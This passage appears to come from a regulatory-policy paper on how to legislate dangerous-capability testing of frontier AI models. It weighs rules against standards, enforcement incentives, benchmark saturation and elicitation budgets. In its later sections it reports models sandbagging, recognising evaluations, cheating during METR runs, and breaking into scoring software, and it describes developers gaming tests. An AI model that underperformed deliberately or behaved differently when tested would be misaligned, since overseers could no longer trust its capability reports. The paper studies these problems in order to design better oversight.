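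Diver argues that adding a list of factors to a vague command clarifies it relatively little if the list doesn't explain what the factors mean and how much weight each one has. The examples in Appendix 3.2 of the Code have this weakness. Parchomovsky and Stein are more optimistic about lists, but applying their pet law only requires deciding whether an animal belongs in the category, while applying a testing duty also requires deciding how much work is enough.

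Whether a phrase is clear depends on who reads it. If every pilot understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the phrase would be as clear as an explicit age limit. People who test advanced models for a living are a small group who read each other's work, so "state of the art" may have a more precise meaning for them than for a judge.

Diver suggests a way to find out, though he warns that the results would only be expensive proxies. A researcher could give invented cases to a sample of the command's audience. Their agreement with one another would measure transparency, their agreement with the lawmaker would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Trying this on 20 professional evaluators with the Heron case would cost little. They would probably agree that the developer should have dealt with the 30 refusals, but they might well disagree about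 whether it should have allowed 50 million tokens.

### Few companies and very different models

The frequency argument is weaker for model testing than for driving. The Code's drafters assumed that the duties for the most advanced models would apply to 5 to 15 companies. A group that size could plausibly run thirty major tests a year, which isn't many. The actual number may be lower, because the Code lets developers do less for a model similar to one they have already assessed.

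The comparison also depends on how many tests the same rule fits, and a coding agent may need quite different testing from a model that designs proteins. Suppose that the 30 tests involve six kinds of model, and each kind needs its own rule at the full €4 million. The rules would then cost €27 million a year, against €15 million for the standard, because each rule would serve only five tests and needs ten to break even.

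That is an extreme case, because some parts of testing are the same for every model. Any tester has to keep logs, check that the tools work, count tokens and notice refusals. These tasks come up thousands of times in a single round of tests, so even a small industry does them often. The frequency argument therefore supports rules for these tasks, but it is much weaker for deciding how intensively to test a new model.

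The saving of €0.4 million per test is also small next to a possible fine of several hundred million euros, so it is hardly a reason for a company to prefer one form of law. It would be worth spending more than that to get a single important decision right. Diver expects lawmakers to reason this way about licences, where cases are few, complicated and valuable to the people involved. He argues that they should care more about getting the right result there, and less about clarity, than when they prohibit ordinary conduct. Driving licences are an exception, because officials issue so many that they need simple criteria. The Code's testing duties resemble licensing, though they don't create a licence, because someone has to predict from limited evidence whether a complicated thing will cause harm.

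Diver also expects to find clear rules where people can easily hide a violation, as with overfishing or the transport of dangerous chemicals, because a clear rule is easier to enforce and so discourages evasion. Under-elicitation is very easy to hide, because a developer can stop at the first reassuring score and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell that anything is missing. A rule about the amount of testing would help only a little, since a developer can spend 20 days testing badly. A rule requiring developers to keep every transcript and record every setting would help more, because a regulator could see how they got the score.

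Kaplow's point about the cost of learning what the law requires applies less to these companies than to ordinary people. A driver won't hire a lawyer to find out what "reasonable care" means on a wet road, but a company that spends billions on computing will readily pay €300,000 for advice. It may still not get a definite answer, because its lawyers can't know what a regulator will decide. How companies respond to that uncertainty is a separate problem. A new company with 50 employees is closer to the driver's position.

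Developers also know far more than the regulator. They know which prompts worked, whether scores were still rising when the token budget ran out, and what they are about to release to customers. This makes a good rule harder to write, because the regulator has to obtain that information or guess. It also makes a standard harder to enforce, because the regulator must judge tests it didn't run. But when enforcing a standard, the regulator can ask for the logs of those tests, whereas a rule has to be written before the tests exist.

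### How decided cases fill in a standard

Court decisions can settle part of a standard's content over time. Suppose a court decides that five days of testing were too few for a coding agent, and developers expect later courts to follow that decision. Developers then know before they start testing that five days is too few for such an agent. In Kaplow's terms, that part of the standard now works like a rule, because its content is settled in advance. Nobody had to write an annex, and the court spent effort only on a dispute that actually arose.

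Precedent can therefore remove much of a standard's cost disadvantage. Suppose that a few published decisions reduce the advice needed for each test from €0.3 million to €0.2 million, and the chance of proceedings from 10% to 5%. The standard then costs €0.3 million per test, or €9 million a year, which is only €2 million more than the rule with one edition. Precedent should help most where conduct is frequent, because frequent conduct produces more disputes for courts to decide, and a standard would otherwise be most expensive there. However, the first company to face proceedings pays for a ruling that its competitors can use for free, and everyone who acts before that ruling has to guess what the standard requires.

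Model testing is a poor setting for this process. There are few companies, and each deals with the same regulator year after year, so a developer may prefer to quietly run extra tests rather than fight a case. If that happens, the dispute ends without a published decision.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Signatories of the Code report their elicitation methods to the AI Office, not to the public, so other developers can't see what the Office has accepted. Even a published decision might have to leave out the most useful parts, because a full account of the scaffold that got a model to break into a network would help criminals as well as other testers.

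The decisions that do appear may settle very little. If five days of testing are ruled too few, developers still won't know whether ten would have been enough, and a case about hacking tests won't help much with virology tests. A large company can partly make up for this by learning from its dealings with the regulator over several models. It may then have something close to a private rule, while a newcomer has only the words "state of the art" to guide it.

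### What a regulator can learn from the first tests

Kaplow assumes that a lawmaker or a company can find out the right level of care by paying for research. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop this assumption. In their model, only the companies know their compliance costs. A regulator who sets a rule has to estimate these costs, whereas one who uses a standard can first watch what companies do and draw conclusions from it.

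Their main example is how much capital banks must hold, but they say the model applies to any required level of care. One of their numerical examples can be applied to testing, with the figures multiplied by €10 million. Deep testing is worth €5 million to the public for each company that does it. It costs €1 million at some companies and €10 million at others. No company would do it voluntarily, because other people get the benefit. The regulator has to set the same requirement for every company and has no idea what share of them have low costs. A company that starts at one level of testing and later switches to the other pays an extra €0.5 million.

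If the regulator must set a rule now, it can only go by averages. Deep testing costs €5.5 million on average and is worth €5 million, so the best rule doesn't require it, and the public gains nothing. If most companies turn out to have low costs, the regulator will have missed a chance to require testing that is worth more than it costs.

Under a standard, the companies move first. One possible outcome is that the low-cost companies start deep testing and the high-cost ones don't, because each type expects many other companies to resemble it and the requirement to suit its own costs. The regulator can then count how many have started deep testing. If more than 55% have, it requires everyone to do it, and the others have to catch up. If fewer have, it sets the low requirement, and the companies doing deep testing cut back. Some companies pay to switch in either case, but the average net gain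 is about €0.76 million per company, compared with zero under the rule.

The standard's advantage is smaller when the regulator knows more at the start. When Kotowski and colleagues made middling shares of low-cost companies more likely and extreme ones less likely, the gain fell to the equivalent of €0.46 million. The advantage also depends on the cost of switching. In a market of many small companies, if switching costs more than deep testing costs a low-cost company, all the companies start at the same level and the regulator learns nothing, so the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

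#### When the companies are large

All this assumes that no single company can influence the requirement, which is doubtful with 5 to 15 developers. Kotowski and colleagues also examine the opposite extreme, a single company that knows the regulator is watching. If its costs are low, the company then has a reason to behave as if they were high. If switching is expensive enough, it can do very little and rely on the regulator to decide that forcing a change would now cost more than it was worth. A rule prevents this because the regulator commits before the company acts.

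A rule isn't always better when companies are large. For some intermediate switching costs, the standard did better even with a single company. In that range, the company starts at the high level, the regulator sets a low requirement, and cutting back is worthwhile only if the company's costs are high. The result that a single company never reveals its costs through its first move also depends on the company having only two levels to choose from.

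A large developer can influence both what counts as the state of the art in model testing and what the regulator believes about costs. If a leading laboratory stops testing at 10 million tokens and reports that more would be wasteful, a regulator with no other evidence may believe it, and smaller companies may copy it. The best protection is evidence from organisations such as AISI and METR, which can test models themselves. A regulator that sees their results depends less on what developers choose to show.

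Switching costs depend on when the regulator examines the tests. Before release, more testing takes computing power and perhaps a few weeks. Once customers have built products on a model, restricting or withdrawing it is much more expensive, and a developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't take it back. A regulator that examines the tests only then may no longer want to insist on what it would have required earlier. So the argument that standards help regulators learn is strongest when the regulator sees results before release.

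The model also leaves out some large problems. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator makes no mistakes, can't impose fines, and knows how much the public gains from more care. They acknowledge that knowing this may be a "formidable requirement" even for banks. For AI models it is probably the hardest assumption to meet, because nobody can say with much confidence how much harm another week of testing would prevent. A developer may also have private information about this, for example if its engineers suspect that a better scaffold would double the score.

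Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a mixture may work better than either form alone. If companies could choose between low, medium and high levels of care, a rule could ban the low level from the start, and the regulator would choose between medium and high after seeing what companies did. The Code's requirement to test a model at least in the ways people will probably use it works roughly like this, because it sets a minimum and leaves open how much further a developer must go. Such a minimum also gives a large developer less to gain from holding back at first, because its cheapest options are already banned.

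## How an uncertain standard changes the amount of testing

Developers probably won't test equally hard under a rule and a standard, although assuming that they do makes the costs of the two easiest to compare. A developer who must test for 20 days knows when to stop, but one who must test "to the state of the art" has to guess how much testing a regulator will require, and may do much less or much more.

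Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed this problem in three papers. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) discusses how it arises in American law, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) gives the mathematics, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) returns to the subject. Craswell and Calfee found that uncertainty gives a firm two opposing incentives. A firm that takes too little care may escape punishment, which makes care less worthwhile. But taking more care improves its chance of avoiding the penalty altogether, and this can be worth far more than the care costs. Economists had mostly overlooked the second incentive because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of policing and not on how bad the conduct was.

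### The developer's calculation

Suppose a developer chooses to do *x* expert-days of testing, where an expert-day is one skilled person's work for one day, and each costs *c*. There is a chance *q* that the regulator examines the testing, and the penalty is *L* if the regulator finds it inadequate. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the regulator would accept *x* days as enough. The developer wants to make this total as small as possible:

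*c*·*x* + *q*·*L*·(1 − *F*(*x*))

The first part is the cost of testing and the second is the expected penalty. Another day of testing is worthwhile if it reduces the expected penalty by more than it costs. At the best stopping point, the cost of one more day equals the reduction in the expected penalty, so *c* = *q*·*L*·*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the amount by which one more day raises the chance of acceptance.

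In the following invented example, a day of testing costs 1, the penalty is 400 and the regulator examines every developer. The developer's best guess is that the regulator will require 100 days, but the true line follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) around that figure, with a standard deviation called the "spread". The line has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 90 and 110 days if the spread is 10 days, and between 60 and 140 days if the spread is 40.

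| | Clear rule of 100 days | Standard, spread of 10 days | Standard, spread of 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best amount of testing (days) | 100 | 124 | 167 |
| Chance of a penalty anyway | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Total expected cost | 100 | 127 | 186 |

If 100 days is also the best amount for society, the developer overcomplies, testing too much under either version of the standard. This happens even though the regulator is as likely to ask for too little as for too much, because falling one day short costs 400 and one extra day costs only 1. Calfee and Craswell show that balanced errors need not cancel out in their more general model either, and that a firm that dislikes risk has an even stronger incentive to overcomply.

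### When enforcement is unlikely

The result changes if the regulator examines only one developer in four. The developer then does best to do no testing, an extreme form of undercompliance, whether the spread is 10 days or 40. Doing no testing carries an expected penalty of about 100. With a spread of 10, the best serious amount of testing is 117 days, which brings the total cost to 121, including the remaining risk of a penalty. With a spread of 40, a day of testing never reduces the expected penalty by as much as the day costs.

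In this example, a small change in the chance of examination can determine whether the developer tests at all. Under a clear rule of 100 days, obeying and disobeying would each cost the developer 100 if the chance of examination were 25%, so any higher chance would make it obey. Under the standard, the developer does no testing until the chance reaches about 31% with the narrow spread or 42% with the wide one, at which point it does 118 or 141 days. Uncertainty therefore makes a developer that complies test more, but also makes it more likely that a developer will do no testing.

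No flat penalty produces exactly 100 days in this example. Calfee and Craswell suggest that a regulator could instead lead developers to expect a lower line. With certain enforcement and a spread of 10, a line centred on about 76 days would produce 100 days of testing. But they warn that little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects people's decisions under it.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that reducing legal uncertainty tends to make people take more compliant positions. This claim fits better when enforcement is unlikely than when it is certain.

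### Penalties that grow with the shortfall

Under a flat penalty, a developer that falls one day short pays as much as one that does no testing. If the regulator instead charges 4 for each missing day, a developer that does no testing still pays 400 on average, but one that falls a single day short pays only 4. When enforcement is certain, the developer now tests for about 107 days with the narrow spread and 127 with the wide one. It stops when its chance of falling short drops to one in four, because another day would then cost 1 and reduce the expected penalty by 4 × ¼ = 1. If the regulator examines only a quarter of developers, another day can never save more than it costs, so the developer again has no reason to test.

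Calfee and Craswell reach a stronger result for a penalty that covers only the *extra* harm caused by falling short. Under such a penalty, uncertainty can only lead to too little care. Suppose the hundredth day of testing prevents 1 unit of harm, earlier days prevent more, and later days less. At 100 days the developer has only an even chance of paying for the harm that another day would prevent, so it counts only half of that harm and stops sooner. If the benefit of a further day is 100 divided by the days already done, the developer stops at about 88 days with the narrow spread and 74 with the wide one. Doubling the penalty would restore 100 days in both cases. If the regulator examined only one developer in four, the penalty would have to be eight times its original size.

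How much precaution people take therefore depends heavily on how courts measure harm. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) illustrates this with legal scholar Marcel Kahan's example of a fence beside a cricket ground. The best height for the fence is ten feet, but the court wrongly requires eleven. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more than it saves, so the owner builds ten feet. If an owner whose fence is under eleven feet is liable for every ball that clears it, the extra foot may be worth building.

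It is easy to tell which balls a higher fence would have stopped, but it would be much harder to tell whether another 60 days of testing would have prevented criminals from using Heron to attack a hospital. Schwartz thinks courts may hold an injurer liable for all the harm when it is hard to separate what more care would have prevented from what would have happened anyway. That would bring back the incentive to do too much. Regulatory fines, by contrast, need not match any harm. The European Commission can choose any amount up to its maximum, so it can fine a developer less for a small shortfall than for a large one, but the law doesn't specify in advance how much less.

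### Which case fits the leading developers

A large fine can make testing worthwhile even when enforcement is unlikely. The company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act. If an expert-day costs €10,000 in pay and computing, and the company sees a 1% chance of the full fine for inadequate testing, the expected fine is €6 million, or the cost of 600 expert-days. With a spread of 40 days, the company would do about 176 days of testing.

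But delay may cost more than pay and computing. If 20 people do the testing, 100 expert-days hold up the release by five working days. If each day of delay costs the company €5 million in lost business, each expert-day costs about €260,000 in total, and the expected fine equals the cost of only 23 expert-days. The company's cheapest option would then be to do no testing. Testing would save it money only if the chance of the full fine exceeded about 4% under a clear 100-day rule, or about 7% under the standard with the wide spread. Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push developers to invest too little in safety, and a race to release first has this effect in the calculation because it makes each day of testing more expensive.

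A large developer is unlikely to do no testing at all, because it has to show a regulator some results, and a missing test is much easier to notice than a weak one. Baker and Raskolnikov include this kind of "targeted" enforcement in their model in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they explain that regulators with limited resources may pursue the worst violations because these are easier to prove or bring in more money. Suppose, in the first example, that the regulator examines every developer that does fewer than ten days of testing but only a quarter of the rest. With either spread, the developer's best choice is exactly ten days, the least testing that avoids certain examination.

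Damage to a developer's reputation can be a second penalty, one that doesn't depend on the regulator. If a government institute shows that Heron can solve 64 hacking tasks when its developer reported 22, banks and governments may stop trusting the developer's other safety claims. The strength of this threat depends on the quality of outside testing, and some customers may be pleased that the model is so capable.

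The most likely outcome is probably too much of the work a regulator can easily count, such as days and attempts, and too little of the work it can't, such as looking for a better scaffold. This prediction is based on incentives, and no one has measured the effect. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that a lack of evidence about the errors courts make and how people respond to them limited the practical value of this line of research.

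### Who can live with the uncertainty

Schuett and colleagues assume that the leading developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, because they are few and have millions of customers and market values in the billions. They want this open-ended regime to apply only to such companies, and say a more rule-based approach might be better if the assumption is wrong. They also argue that elicitation duties should stay abstract for now, partly because the best techniques can differ between models and a developer's own staff are best placed to find them.

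The assumption is reasonable about survival, since a company worth hundreds of billions of euros won't fail because it did 67 unnecessary days of testing. But Baker and Raskolnikov point out that uncertainty makes even sophisticated firms worse off when regulators target the worst violations or punish them more heavily. A firm is penalised for falling short but gets no reward for far exceeding the law's demands, and it can recover only a little of the loss by adjusting its effort. They say this explains why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules to get that clarity. They find an exception for firms that act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator, but the AI Act does not require such approval before a model's release.

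An uncertain standard is riskier for small firms. The AI Act's maximum fine is at least €15 million, so a company with annual revenue of €20 million could in theory lose three-quarters of it, while a very large company could lose no more than 3%. Newcomers also know less about what the regulator will accept. In the first example, if an established developer faces a spread of 10 days and a newcomer a spread of 40, the same legal duty costs the established developer 127 and the newcomer 186, which is almost 50% more. The newcomer also does 43 more days of testing, on what may be a less dangerous model.

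Uncertainty may also stop a company from entering the market at all. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2017) models a firm that must invest before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. If the firm is unsure whether the regulator will impose requirements, a fixed rule can encourage investment, because the regulator can commit to an average burden. If the firm is unsure only how much the regulator will require, letting the regulator decide later can be just as good for investment or better, provided that requirements rise less and less steeply as the harm increases. A start-up may be unsure whether its model will count as one of the most advanced, while a leading laboratory knows that the duties apply to it and is unsure only how much testing they will require. By this reasoning, a clear threshold for who must test would do more for small firms than a clear number of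 testing days.

Both sides of this debate have a stake in the outcome. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that calls for legal certainty usually favor some parties over others. A large developer that asks for a precise testing protocol may get one that suits its models and equipment, and a start-up that asks for clarity may mainly want a less demanding requirement.

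### When more testing does harm

In Calfee and Craswell's model, extra care costs the firm money but makes everyone else safer. Extra testing of AI models can also leave other people worse off, most simply because it takes time. Few people are good at this work, and if they spend 67 extra days repeating tests, they can't spend those days improving safeguards. Customers also wait longer for a product that may already be safe.

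Thorough elicitation also creates dangers. A model with no refusals, powerful tools and plenty of time would be especially useful to a criminal, and each additional person or outside organisation with access to it increases the risk of a leak. Some techniques also require dangerous material. For example, to use Taylor and colleagues' method for unlocking a sandbagging model in a weapons test, someone would first have to write down a correct answer to a weapons question.

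Tests can also cause harm while they are running. In 2026, hacking tests at more than one leading developer reached the computer systems of real organisations. A developer that fears a penalty for weak elicitation has a reason to give the model more attempts, more tools and fewer restrictions. The formula above includes the developer's costs from those choices, but not the harm to an outside organisation whose systems the model breaks into. Any requirement to test thoroughly should therefore also require developers to keep the tests contained.

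How much testing is worthwhile also depends on what the results are for. Once Heron had solved 50 tasks, its developer would have to add the extra safeguards it had promised, and learning whether the model could solve 64 or 80 wouldn't change that. It would be sensible to stop there unless a higher score would trigger stronger safeguards. But a developer judged only on whether it brought out the model's *full* capabilities would still be under pressure to continue.

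### How people respond to each legal form

The calculations so far assume that developers weigh costs and probabilities correctly. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, asks what changes if they don't. People tend to read unclear information in their own favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In one set of experiments that Korobkin describes, people read the facts of a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and each group thought the facts favoured its own side.

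Self-serving bias matters more under a standard, because a rule leaves less room for interpretation. Managers who want to launch a model next week may sincerely believe that its testing was state of the art. Korobkin expects risk aversion to make people too cautious under standards, and self-serving bias to make them less cautious than economists would otherwise predict. This bias should also produce more court cases, since both sides will expect to win.

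Regulators have biases too. Korobkin discusses hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened. A regulator who knows that Heron can solve 64 tasks may find it obvious that the developer should have used a better scaffold. Developers who expect this will probably test more, or at least keep more detailed records of why they stopped testing.

Johnston (1991) argues in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* that a little uncertainty about what counts as compliance can improve a rule, because it weakens the artificial incentive to do exactly what the rule specifies. The paper discusses a rule requiring drivers to stop, get out and look before crossing a railway. A driver who barely complies is fully protected from liability, so the rule gives no reason to do more. Drivers may still take extra care to avoid harms the rule doesn't cover, such as their own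 injuries. A developer required to test for 20 days might likewise continue to 40 to protect its reputation.

None of this work tested how firms respond to an uncertain standard. Johnston's argument is theoretical, and the experiments on self-serving bias involved individuals playing roles in a lawsuit. Engineers, lawyers and executives all take part in a developer's decision, and they might correct one another's wishful thinking, or reinforce it when a competitor is about to release a model.

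## Why fixed testing mandates go out of date

In the invented cost example, a testing rule stopped being cheaper than a standard once it needed rewriting three times a year. Regulators seem to expect that detailed rules would need frequent revision. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act and American guidance both require evaluation without specifying how to do it. They attribute this to how quickly a prescriptive rule would become obsolete. Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar argument in 1978 to defend open-ended safety duties for nuclear reactors.

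A fixed mandate can fail because the test becomes too easy, testers find better ways to elicit capabilities, the measure becomes unreliable, or developers optimise for the test. A test that has become too easy flags every new model, while outdated elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

### Tests become too easy

On July 11, 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by turning several weeks of research into a question that a computer could mark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was about 5%, and that Epoch had said AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model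 had solved. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 had been climbing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the problems with a corrected set of 43. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores on the new set of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. The corrections may account for part of the jump, because a right answer earns no point when the answer key is wrong.

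Tier 4 lasted little more than a year, even though it was suitably difficult when it came out. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known software benchmark, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and Tier 4 met that condition.

Some tests of hacking, a dangerous capability, have become too easy for new models, as mathematics tests have. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model. If a law required developers to run ExploitBench and a new model also scored 100% next year, a regulator could not tell from the score whether that model was more dangerous than Astra.

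A saturated test still shows that models are dangerous, but not how much they differ. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that solved half the tasks. Every leading model would now solve more than half and need the safeguards, which may well be right. But the test would no longer distinguish a model that helps a beginner attack a small business from one that can attack a power grid unaided, and those two probably need different safeguards.

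### Testers find better techniques

Outdated elicitation is more dangerous, because it produces low scores that look reassuring. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, examined how this problem changes from one generation of models to the next. In their main experiment, they gave three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and ran each task five times under each condition. They summarised long histories so that the models could use budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. They deliberately kept their methods simple, so a tester who tuned the scaffold to each task could probably get better performance from the same models.

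Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget can understate capability by more as models advance. A token limit written into law can therefore become less adequate, even if it was generous when the law passed.

Long tasks use more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first, and newer models are the ones able to finish them. AISI gives the example of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Clause A allows 10 million per attempt, so even the models that could complete the attack would have failed under it. The same limit would also have hidden models' success at some shorter attacks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks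 systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some only with 50 million.

Improvements in scaffolding are harder to write into a rule than a bigger budget. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its o3-mini model solved 32% of the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch got only 11% from the same model with Epoch's own scaffold. Epoch's notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* say that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more test-time compute, or that its different selection of problems may have been easier. Either result would have satisfied a law that only required developers to "run FrontierMath".

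Lawmakers who copy test settings from published research will also be copying settings chosen for weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in thousands of academic papers with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the gap was 3.5 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect guesses about dates.

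### The measure stops being reliable

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these estimates robust.

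Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under one scoring method and far exceed it under the other two. The drafter could have specified that cheating counts as failure, but only after realising that models would cheat often enough to matter. Even then, that may not be the right choice, because a model that breaks into the scoring software during a hacking test has failed the exercise but has also shown that it can break into software.

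AISI's own estimates were limited in a different way. The longest task in its suite of short hacking exercises takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at almost all of the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not tell how long a task must be before they start to fail. Its estimates for the two models therefore have very large upper margins of error.

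A test may also have been wrong from the start. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had treated a 10% error rate as a conservative assumption. If a legislature had copied the original Tier 4 problems into an annex, developers would have had to keep running the 19 faulty ones until it amended the law.

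### Developers optimise for the test

Once a test has legal consequences, developers have a reason to prepare for it. They may also do so by accident, because test questions can end up in training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 academic studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to models in about a year just by running tests. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the old software flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it also built a new version from flaws of the previous three months.

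Contamination usually raises a score, but a developer whose model is being tested for dangerous capabilities may prefer a low one. The developer could train the model to refuse the tasks in Annex 1 but leave it willing to do the same things when a user words the request differently. This can happen without bad intent, since an engineer who adds the annex to the refusal training examples might sincerely think of it as a safety improvement.

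Models can also tell tests from ordinary use at least some of the time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank a random test transcript above a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when prompted to, but in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. A fixed public test would still make the problem worse, since a model could learn to recognise its tasks.

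### Car emissions and workplace chemicals

Something similar happened in European car regulation. Until 2017, carmakers measured the emissions of new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a prescribed sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. It lasted about 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and averaged 34 km/h, and its urban part dated from 1970. Engineers knew every acceleration in advance and could tune the car for the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that in 2001 new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that by 2015 the gap had grown to about 42%. In 2014 it found that modern diesel cars on real roads emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides.

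Much of this gap was legal, but Volkswagen's part was illegal. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

From September 2017, new car models had to pass a longer and faster laboratory cycle and a drive on public roads with portable measuring equipment. The route, traffic and weather vary, so engineers can't tune a car to a single sequence. But the road test is less precise than the laboratory test, because portable equipment is less accurate and no two drives are alike. Partly for this reason, and partly to give manufacturers time, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test.

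American limits on workplace chemicals went out of date without anyone gaming them. For toluene, a solvent found in many paints and glues, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows an average of 200 parts per million in the air over a working day, under a rule that cites a 1967 technical standard. A professional association whose 1968 list supplied many of OSHA's other limits now recommends 20 parts per million. An employer can therefore comply with OSHA's limit while exposing workers to 150 parts per million, well above current expert advice.

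OSHA adopted most of these limits in 1971, during a two-year period when Congress let it turn existing technical standards into law without the usual procedure. Changing them has been much harder. In 1989 OSHA issued a single rule covering 428 substances, with new or stricter limits for 376 of them. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, and the old limits returned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a major safety or health rule.

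### Why US federal rules cite a dated edition

A US federal agency can make an outside document binding by citing it in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, allows this only for the edition it has approved. If a private committee later revises its technical standard, the old version stays in force until the agency changes its rule.

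Two requirements explain this restriction. First, federal agencies can generally bind people only to rules they have published. A cited document counts as published if the people affected can reasonably obtain it and the Register's director has approved the citation, and the director can't approve a text that nobody has written yet. Second, an agency must normally let the public comment before it changes a rule. If a rule adopted each new edition automatically, a private committee could change people's legal duties without the director's approval or public comment.

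For AI testing, this could cause long delays. Suppose an agency cited the 2026 edition of a testing protocol and the committee published a much better one in 2027. Developers would have to keep following the 2026 edition until the agency finished a new rule. At OSHA's average pace, a test that lasted as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 would be saturated less than a fifth of the way through the rulemaking. The drafting budget in the worked example would easily pay for one new edition a year, so time is the greater obstacle.

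### Ways to keep a rule current

#### Expiry dates

A lawmaker can set a date on which the prescribed test lapses. This puts pressure on officials to replace it, but anyone who prefers no rule then only has to delay the replacement. Developers planning their testing near that date also can't be sure what will apply.

A default can prevent the gap. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes one in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A state agency would have set the threshold from January 1, 2027, but if it missed that date, the old threshold would have stayed in force. This avoids a gap but removes much of the pressure on the agency to act. A testing law could instead require developers to test to the state of the art once the annex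 lapses, until a new one appears. Developers would then have a reason to want the annex renewed.

Setting a calendar date for a testing rule to expire means guessing how fast the technology will change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions fail. A testing rule could likewise expire once, say, three models had each solved 90% of the tasks it requires. This would follow the technology more closely but give developers less certainty, because a competitor's result could change their duties halfway through testing. A transition period of a few months would reduce this problem.

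#### Scheduled review

A duty to review the test reduces certainty only slightly, since the old test applies until a new one replaces it. But the review may lead to nothing. The EU's 2007 car emissions regulation required the Commission to keep the driving cycle under review and adapt it if it no longer reflected real emissions, yet new models did not have to pass a road test until 2017. A review clause is more useful if it requires the regulator to publish its findings and give reasons for leaving the test unchanged, because critics then have something specific to challenge.

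#### Delegated updating

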